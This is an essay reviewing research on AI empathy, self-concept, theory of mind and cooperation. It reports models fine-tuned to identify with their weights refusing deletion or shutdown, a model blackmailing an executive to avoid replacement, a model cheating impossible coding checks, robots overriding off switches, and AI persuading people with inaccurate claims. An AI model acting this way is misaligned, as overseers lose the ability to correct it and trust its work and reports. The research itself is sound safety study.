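Overlap training assumes that the word "you" refers to something stable in a language model. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, provide some evidence that it doesn't. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A model that favours itself will put its own name after "wonderful" and the other name after "terrible".

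GPT-4o favoured itself almost every time on OpenAI's public website. This preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the programming interface, without a hidden instruction identifying the model, but they could restore or reverse the preference with one sentence.

| Condition | GPT-4o's choices that favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 52.7% |
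| Told that it is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| Told that it is Gemini | 0.2% |

Two models even favoured "Kingo", a made-up AI system, when told that they were Kingo. Telling a model that it was not ChatGPT didn't produce the same preference for ChatGPT, so seeing the name wasn't enough to cause the bias. The bias also affected judgments with possible consequences, such as assessments of job candidates.

These models strongly tended to favour whatever "you" referred to, but the prompt determined what that was. In the burglar texts, "you" is a thief, so training that brings the thief's representation closer to Bob's may have little effect on the assistant that answers a customer. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's as the two sides of the pair. That would be a better target, because most people deal with the model in its assistant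 role.

Models also seem to know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine tests covering areas such as cheating on tasks, misuse, and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour. When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what it did, which made them close to useless.

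When the model could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves. The self-reports seem to express a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Larger and newer models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

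People have internal representations of themselves that they can't put into words, and a model might too. But a model's statement that it cares about its users is poor evidence that it will treat them well.

#### Giving a model a self

Developers can also train a model to have a particular self-conception. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of five models to identify with one of five things: the model's weights (its parameters), the running process, the family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. For each identity, they used 1,200 short answers that expressed no wishes or value judgments. A model might learn that it is its file of weights and ends when that file no longer exists anywhere, but not that this would be bad.

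When a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of the weights, models that identified with their weights refused more often than untrained models, by 45 percentage points. Models that identified with a running process became 52 points more likely to refuse to let it be ended. The increases were 27 points for family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. In most cases, however, the models became more willing to give up things they did not identify with.

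What models counted as themselves also affected their willingness to be shut down. Untrained models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1 percent of answers, compared with 70 percent for models that identified with their weights after training. In 74 percent of answers, the latter approved of being shut down if an identical copy took over the work, compared with 47 percent for untrained models.

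Hao and Ho's experiment offers some encouragement for overlap training, because what a model identifies with does affect what it protects. A model that counted its users as part of itself might protect them too, but that remains a guess, since none of the five identities in the experiment included people. The approach also carries a danger, because a developer who gives a model a clearer self in order to link it to others may also give it something to defend against the people who want to correct it. In the experiment, trained models given control over a successor tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

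### Agents that count another's payoff

A designer can avoid the question of the self by writing the other party's outcomes directly into the machine's objective. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* does this for agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma. Each cell below lists the agent's points first and its partner's second.

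| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour, an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy, written $G$. In these games it comes down to expected points with a minus sign, so lower is better. The agent scores each action by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}.$$

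The number $\lambda$ sets how much the partner's outcome counts. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it considers only its partner's outcome, and at one half it weighs both equally. A separate part of the agent predicts what the partner will do, so the researchers can change $\lambda$ without changing how the agent makes those predictions.

The payoffs show roughly how much concern cooperation requires. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $q$ and considers only the current round. Cooperating then costs the agent $1 + q$ points on average and gives the partner $4 - q$ more, so the agent cooperates when

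$$\lambda(4 - q) > (1 - \lambda)(1 + q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > \frac{1+q}{5}.$$

The agent will cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4, which means valuing the partner's points at more than two thirds of its own. If the partner is sure to defect, $\lambda$ only has to be above 0.2, because by cooperating the agent loses one point and the partner gains four.

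Between those values, for example with $\lambda$ at 0.3, the agent cooperates with partners it expects to defect and defects against partners it expects to cooperate. It does this because it weighs its own loss from each move against its partner's gain, and takes no account of what either player deserves. The formula accounts for the partner's welfare but not for reciprocity, which is distinct from concern.

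The simulated agents played many rounds and chose with some randomness, so their behaviour needn't change at exactly these values. They shifted sharply but continuously from defection to cooperation as both partners' concern increased together. When the researchers fixed one partner's concern and varied the other's, the apparent boundary depended on the path they took across it. A system near such a boundary could be hard to predict, since the same amount of concern might go with cooperation in one case and defection in another.

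Agents with no concern for their partners ($\lambda = 0$) failed to cooperate even when they learned to predict those partners better as they played. Learning helped a little near the boundary. Planning further ahead greatly increased cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which copied the agent's move from the previous round, but slightly reduced cooperation when the agent saw little sign of reciprocity.

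Making $\lambda$ depend on how the partner behaves is the obvious way to stop partners from exploiting a caring agent, and the agents already estimate how much their partners care. But a machine that cared only about those who cared about it would offer little protection to people who had nothing to give back.

The researchers also set $\lambda$ by hand, so the experiment shows what follows once a machine cares but doesn't explain how it would come to care. The agents have no shared feelings, and nothing in the model corresponds to tone. The experiment measures only choices in a world with two players and two possible moves.

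#### A rule for being kind to everyone

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes a more ambitious objective. Hewson worries that training on human feedback shapes how a model behaves without giving it a reason to care, and would have the machine try to maximise the rewards of everyone it knows of, for all time. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses its action $a_t$ to achieve

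$$\max_{a_t}\ \sum_{j \in M} E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, R_j(a_k^j)\right].$$

$M$ is the set of known individuals, $R_j$ is the reward function of person $j$, and $a_k^j$ is what that person does at time $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. $E$ again stands for expected value.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses would help reduce the favouritism that empathy produces. The machine would have to weigh Sheri Summers's gain from jumping the waiting list against the losses of the children she passed. But maximising the total can also be unfair, since it would give Ben all ten chips and Ana none. The total may also be highest if the machine drugs people or changes what they find rewarding, which is the defect Byrnes sees in Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward.

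Hewson starts by assuming that people's reward functions and ways of choosing resemble the machine's own, because the machine will estimate theirs from what it has in common with them. Soares says a machine without a body like ours would not have enough in common with us. If it had learned to enjoy tidy data, it might conclude that the widower needs his files sorted. Hewson offers the objective as an example and thinks people should agree on the final version democratically, so they would have to settle the dispute about sums and fair shares.

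#### Overlap that nobody wrote in

Similar representations of self and other may also develop without a special penalty. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) looked for them in small neural networks that learned a cooperative game called Frog and Toad. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Wyrick compared how the network's units responded when its own character lost energy, which stands in for distress, and when its partner did.

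Shared patterns emerged when the network was a suitable size and the game linked the two characters' fortunes. In Wyrick's explanation, a very large network can memorise each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse what it has learned about its own distress when it deals with its partner's. Wyrick identified some units that supported self-preservation and others that contributed to helping, and regards one of the helping circuits as influenced by empathy.

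If the pressure to economize causes networks to share representations, making them bigger could remove that pressure, and empathy might not appear by itself in ever larger systems. But a language model has to predict millions of different people, so even a huge one benefits from reusing what it learns. The networks in the game were also trained by supervised learning, with the right answer given for every example. We can therefore learn more from the results about how a network represents a partner it has learned to help than about why it would choose to help one.

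### Turning emotions up and down

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model rather than a toy system. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters feeling each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Each emotion had a characteristic pattern of activations, which they called an emotion vector.

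A vector found this way might respond only to emotional words, so the researchers tested prompts in which a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, before the model began its reply.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activity or subtracted them while it worked, a technique called steering. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the desperation pattern raised the rate,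 and adding the calm pattern lowered it.

Other emotions had less simple effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount of anger the model revealed the affair to the whole company, losing its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths are chronically under-aroused, and the nervousness result would fit that idea if it were applied to machines. The calm result doesn't fit, because a calm agent is also under-aroused in some sense, yet this one behaved better.

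In another test, the model had to write code that passed a set of impossible checks. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the checks without solving the problem. Adding this vector made the model cheat more often, while adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

These experiments measured harmful choices in a capable language model, and changing the emotion directly showed that it helped cause those choices. This makes them better evidence about safety than the burglar test. They are still limited because Anthropic was studying its own product, the scenarios were fictional, and the released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

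*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering on nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. All nine responded in the expected direction. The size of the response varied several hundredfold even though the steering was about equally strong, mostly because the models arrange their activations differently rather than because some represent emotions more strongly. An amount of steering toward calm that is safe for one model might therefore be far too much or too little for another. These responses are changes in how strongly the intended emotion registered, so they don't show whether small models would also blackmail less.

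#### Knowing desperation from both sides

Desperation, calm, anger and nervousness in these tests mostly concern the pressure on the assistant itself, and none of them is empathy. The closest is the "loving" vector, which became active when a user said that everything was terrible, both before and during a sympathetic reply. Researchers could test whether this vector leads to safer choices by turning it up in the blackmail test and measuring whether the assistant blackmails the executive less often.

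There is already a reason to doubt that engineered empathy makes machines behave more safely. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It became active again when the model, as Alex, considered its own position with seven minutes left and decided to blackmail him. The model used the same representation for his desperation and its own. This form of self-other overlap arose without being engineered, and it did not protect the executive.

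One case can't refute overlap training, which changes different activations by a different method. Timing may also matter. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors mostly track what is relevant to the text at that moment, so the executive's distress may no longer have been active when the model made its choice. A person can also feel another's desperation and then forget it once their own job is at stake, which is why Byrnes wants the other person's feelings to produce a reward or a penalty rather than merely register.

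#### Composed words, desperate choices

In the coding test, the model's tone was a poor guide to what it was doing. When Anthropic's researchers reduced calm, the model cheated, and its output included outbursts in capital letters and open questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Increasing desperation raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical. Someone checking the text for signs of stress would have noticed the outbursts but missed the cheating in those composed cases.

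Developers who want a kinder machine could easily end up training only its tone. A rater can see whether an answer sounds warm, but may not be able to tell whether it is right. If raters prefer sympathetic answers, a model may learn to agree with an unhappy user who is mistaken. Byrnes expects an ordinary assistant to become a flatterer in this way. Training could also make a model sound unemotional, but Anthropic warns that this might leave the underlying representations of emotion in place and teach the model to hide them.

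Its researchers would prefer to monitor the vectors directly, so that someone checks the output more closely when desperation surges. They also suggest changing the text used in the first stage of training, most of which is written by people. The emotion vectors come largely from this stage, and later training adjusts when they become active. Developers could include more writing in which people stay composed under pressure and are warm without losing their judgment. A model that learned calm from such examples might cheat and threaten less, but it would still need a reason to care about the executive.

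## Whether understanding other minds makes a machine safer

A machine that cared about people would still have to find out what they want, and people rarely give complete instructions. Someone who asks a robot for coffee doesn't add that it shouldn't step on the cat. A machine with theory of mind could fill in what the person left out, and could stop or ask when it wasn't sure. But con artists rely on theory of mind too, so the ability could also make a machine more dangerous.

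### Inferring a goal from an action

A planner starts with a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what somebody did and works out which goals and beliefs would make it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as a model of how people understand one another's actions. It relies on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal $g$ after an observer sees an action $a$:

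$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

Suppose a student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, and there may be a Mexican truck behind the building. You think he is equally likely to prefer either. Then he walks past the Korean truck. If a student who preferred Korean food would do this 10 percent of the time, and one who preferred Mexican food 80 percent of the time, the probability that he prefers Mexican rises from 50 percent to

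$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 89\%.$$

In an experiment from *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), the student finds a Lebanese truck behind the building, so he turns round and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and wrongly expected to find it there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. To reach the same conclusion, a model has to infer his desires and beliefs together. The paper's model assumes that people see whatever is in their line of sight, revise their beliefs sensibly, and usually take an efficient route to what they want.

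Sixteen participants watched 73 such scenes, in which a triangle represented the student, and rated what he wanted and what he had believed. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of their model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
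| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A simple rule based on which way the triangle moved predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it did much worse on desires. It also did much worse in a second experiment, where participants inferred the positions of hidden food carts from someone's path. The rule's correlation in that experiment was 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

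These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because the triangle had no real desires to infer. A machine that matched people's judgments perfectly would also make their mistakes, but a robot that has to help someone needs to know what that person really wants.

### Learning what someone wants while helping them

A robot that watched you every morning could infer that you value coffee. If it then adopted your reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of for you. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by treating the problem as a two-player game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The robot is therefore rewarded for getting you coffee if you want it, and benefits from finding out whether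 you do.

The person also gains when the robot learns, so she has a reason to teach it. In one of their examples, the two make paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to her, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. The robot doesn't know $\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumes people always act as they would if nobody were watching will misread such lessons.

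Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, extended the game so that the robot expects the human to teach it. In their simulated kitchen, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. When she waits instead of adding spinach, the robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added some. A robot that assumes she is acting as though it already knew which dish she wanted does not make this inference.

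With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time when the robot expected the person to teach it, compared with 46 percent when it didn't. Those rates are for simulated people who chose fairly rationally. When their choices were much more erratic, the rates fell to 29 and 24 percent.

### When a robot would accept being switched off

A robot that is certain its goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to protect its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once someone has turned it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show how doubt about the goal can change this. The robot in their model has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide.

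Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it only when it is, so asking her is worth 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from her decision whether the plan is good.

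This weakens when people make mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability, above one half, that the plan is good, and let $e$ be the probability that she decides wrongly, whichever kind of plan it is. Asking is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$, so asking is better when

$$e < 1 - p.$$

If the stakes are equal either way, the robot defers to a person only when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60 percent confident defers to someone who errs less than 40 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent confident overrides anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time.

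Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch. But a machine with misplaced confidence in its own judgment would withhold the switch from adults too.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The machine's confidence comes from assumptions that its programmers supply and can get wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which errors in the reward function remove the robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. He thinks researchers should look for systems that would obey even if most of their assumptions were wrong, so long as one small, verified module worked.

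*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this cooperative kind will shut down when asked if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly. Another, roughly, is that the robot knows what the person has observed. The robot might still obey if these conditions fail, but it is awkward to rely on the robot knowing what the person has observed, because people most need an off switch when they have noticed something the machine hasn't.

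A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It sees a woman take the pavement. If she is just going somewhere, she might do so half the time even if the grass were allowed, so the probability that the grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds. If she is teaching, she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so her staying off it would make the robot certain that it is forbidden. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson would therefore be certain when it should put the probability at only two thirds.

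The opposite mistake, treating a lesson as ordinary behaviour, does less damage. Milli and Dragan prove this for any game in which the two players share a payoff $U$. Give each payoff two subscripts, the first for what the person does and the second for what the robot expects her to do, with T for teaching and A for simply acting. Then

$$U_{TT} \ge U_{TA} \ge U_{AA} \ge U_{AT}.$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot does best with the person it was built for. The middle one assumes that when a robot doesn't expect to be taught, teaching it works at least as well as not teaching it. The worst pairing is a robot that expects to be taught with a person who isn't teaching.

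Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of them while trying to teach a learner which colours were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was slightly worse at identifying the safe colours than the one that didn't, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that this is because people vary in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model that predicted people's actions better could be worse at inferring what they wanted.

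This result suggests that the 97 percent in the simulated kitchen may not hold elsewhere, since the simulated cooks behaved exactly as the robot assumed. It also suggests that a machine can get better at predicting its users without getting better at understanding what they want.

### Using the same skill to manipulate people

In these cooperative games, the robot receives the same reward as the person. A robot with a different reward could still infer what the person wants, but it would use that knowledge differently.

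Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, worked with 26 industry practitioners to imagine everyday products with theory of mind. They explain that such products would have to detect passing states such as frustration, hesitation about a purchase, or an intention to give up on a task. A shopping assistant that detects hesitation could ask what is worrying the customer, or tell her that the price goes up in five minutes. If its developers reward it for sales, it will learn to use whichever response sells more.

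The argument about the off switch has the same weakness. A person's decision about whether to use the switch informs the robot only if it depends on whether the robot's plan is good. A robot that gains from getting its way, and can predict which description of the plan she will approve, has a reason to give her that description, so she may leave the robot on even when the plan is bad.

### How well language models read minds

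Researchers often test language models on stories adapted from tests for children, such as the one about Sally and Anne. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that most researchers who have examined these models are sceptical of their abilities. It cites Tomer Ullman, who found that models failed after trivial changes to a familiar story. For instance, if Anne moves the object into a glass box, Sally will see it when she comes back, but a model that has learned only the usual version may still predict that she will look in the old hiding place.

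Several of these criticisms concern models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, which are long outdated, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Objections to the tests still apply to newer models. The main one, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, is that the stories are static, artificial and told from an outside observer's perspective. An assistant has to follow a user whose mood and intentions change during the conversation, partly in response to what the assistant says, and a perfect score on these stories wouldn't show that it can do this.

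More recent doubts appear in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a January 2026 workshop (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Maarten Sap, a language technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described critical gaps in how current models make inferences about individuals, relationships and cultures. The Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. He thinks the core of theory of mind is recognising how a particular person's traits carry over between situations, which a short story about a stranger can hardly measure.

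Mistakes in ordinary use can be mundane. In the same volume, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, an AI agent that has introduced more than 11,000 online students at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. Users often asked for corrections to what it had recorded about them. If a student wrote that he worked in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI might record his location as Seoul and recommend the wrong people. Kim and her colleagues' remedy is for SAMI to let the student object, then trace the error, correct the record and explain the change. For safety, letting users correct the system may matter more than a slightly higher test score.

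### AI against expert persuaders

If theory of mind helps people manipulate one another, a very persuasive AI might seem to have a lot of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants' opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

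| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still did worse than the AI. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

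The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their sense that it had understood them.

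Human persuaders who relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can be very persuasive, but weak evidence that it persuades by understanding people's minds. However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if it looked for each person's weak points.

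The claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Misleading someone who can't check the facts in time doesn't require a subtle theory of that person's mind.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections that are a long way off, but less so about human oversight, because persuasion only has to last until the overseer approves a machine's plan.

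### Understanding with and without concern

One response is that the ability to infer what a person thinks is safe only in a machine that also cares about that person. The cooperative games support this indirectly, because they build in that concern from the start. A better test would vary the machine's ability to infer thoughts and its concern for the person separately.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents* and in Yoshida and Man's experiments, better information about a partner wasn't enough to make a simulated agent cooperate or help if it had no concern for that partner. Böckler and colleagues' results on compassion training suggest the same is true of people.

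In the burglar experiment, overlap training made language models deceive Bob far less often but left them able to track his beliefs, which deception requires. So, at least in simple stories, developers can reduce deception without making a model much worse at working out what people believe.

None of these experiments tested a skilled manipulator with a person it could exploit. A more informative experiment would train four versions of one language model, with or without better inference about users' beliefs and with or without concern for their welfare. Each version would then advise people in situations where it could gain by misleading them. If the claim is right, better inference should make the unconcerned model more harmful and the concerned one more helpful. If better inference made both safer or both more dangerous, the claim would be wrong.

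Concern for people isn't enough to make a machine safe either. The robot in the off-switch game has the person's good as its only goal, yet it still overrides her if it is too confident in its judgment. A machine with a bad model of someone could do a great deal of damage while trying to help her. Hewson's proposal to combine theory of mind with kindness would face this problem too. The machine would also need to remain uncertain about its reading of people, even as it became more capable.

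### Whether it has to be the human kind

People use theory of mind alongside other concerns, such as who can be trusted, what others will think and whether the group might throw them out. In their introduction to the workshop proceedings, Alon and colleagues ask whether machines could have the benefits of this ability without the emotions and motives that accompany it in people. They aren't sure the idea is even coherent.

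One argument is that engineers are too quick to treat human biases as errors. Such biases can foster trust between people and reduce the effort of predicting what others will do. A machine without them might reason well about a puzzle and still behave in ways that nobody around it could understand. A contrasting argument is that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the goal at all. A machine that didn't imitate it might avoid some human failings, and people might be less likely to mistake it for a person.

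Baker's model is some evidence that the ability can be separated from the motives. It has no fear or concern for its reputation, yet its inferences about what a student wanted for lunch closely matched people's. Working out why a friend has gone quiet is much harder. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine should start by using its own thinking to simulate anyone it knows nothing about, as children seem to do. That would work badly if its thinking were as unlike ours as Soares expects. Language models may have a better starting point, since they are trained on a vast amount of what people write about one another.

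If designers can separate understanding people from the motives that accompany it in humans, they can leave out envy and the fear of exclusion. But those motives also restrain people. Someone who uses what he knows about his friends to cheat them may lose them, and that loss usually matters to him. A machine that understood people equally well wouldn't care about such a loss unless someone had given it a reason to.

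## Whether more reasoning helps or hurts cooperation

A clever enough machine could work out that groups do better when everyone cooperates, but also that it gains by defecting in a social dilemma. Psychologists have long argued about which conclusion people reach when they stop to think, and researchers have now studied the same question in language models.

### Fast and slow decisions in people

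*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies of people playing economic games. Those who decided faster cooperated more. Contributions also rose when experimenters forced people to decide quickly or encouraged them to trust their intuitions, and fell when people were made to wait and reflect.

Rand, Greene and Nowak explained cooperation in laboratory games as a habit. In daily life we meet the same people again and they can punish us for cheating, so cooperation usually benefits us. People bring the habit into the laboratory, where they play once with strangers and cooperating costs them money. If they have time to think, they notice this and keep more for themselves.

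In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. David Rand advised on the design. Students in groups of four each received $4, or a similar sum in local money, and chose how much to put into a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Half had to decide within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long. The table shows how much more the hurried group contributed, in percentage points.

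| | Everyone included | Only people who kept to the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |

The two columns show opposite results because 66 percent of the people told to hurry took too long. The 2012 analysis excluded such people, which can create a difference even when the instructions have no effect. Suppose 40 in every 100 people decide quickly by temperament and give 70 percent of their money, while the other 60 decide slowly and give 50 percent. If the instructions have no effect, the hurried group and the comparison group both give 58 percent on average. Removing the slow people from the hurried group raises its average to 70 percent, so hurrying seems to add 12 percentage points.

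Keeping everyone in the analysis also has a drawback, because an instruction has little effect on people who ignore it. In the replication, 34 percent of people told to hurry decided within ten seconds, but so did 7.5 percent of those told to wait, so the instructions moved only about 27 percent of people across the ten-second limit. If hurrying affected nobody else, an effect of up to 7 points on those people would still fit within the margin of error. But most of the people who missed the limit had hurried too. In all but one laboratory, people told to hurry averaged 11 to 16 seconds, while people told to wait averaged 22 to 34. A large effect of haste should therefore have been visible.

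Pooling more studies hasn't produced strong evidence that people cooperate more when they rely on intuition. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies and supported the idea. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) then combined 82 experiments with 29,315 people. Researchers in these experiments had hurried, distracted or tired their participants, or told them how to decide. Relying on intuition raised contributions by 2.2 points, about half of Rand's earlier estimate on the same basis. Even this smaller effect depended on six experiments that told people to follow emotion instead of reason, which participants may have understood as a request to be nice. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and no longer statistically significant. A single study would need about 50,000 people to reliably detect an effect that small.

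Rand (2019) defended the hypothesis in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, which pooled 91 experiments. He argued that many failures to support it come from poor designs, in which participants ignore the time limit or misunderstand the game. Kvarven and colleagues checked the first explanation and found no sign that effects were larger in studies where participants complied better with the time limit. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports a positive result from a group unconnected with Rand, which it describes as the first after 12 independent studies had found none. But Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, point out that ten seconds is a long time to decide, especially for people who have already studied the instructions at leisure. When they put the time limit on the instructions themselves, cooperation fell.

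So people's first impulse is probably not much more cooperative than their second thoughts, at least in games like these.

### Language models that think before they give

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title from the 2012 paper and tests that paper's idea on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

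Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, in a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them all. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four players, so a contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58 percent.

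They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies, running each game 100 times. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
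| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

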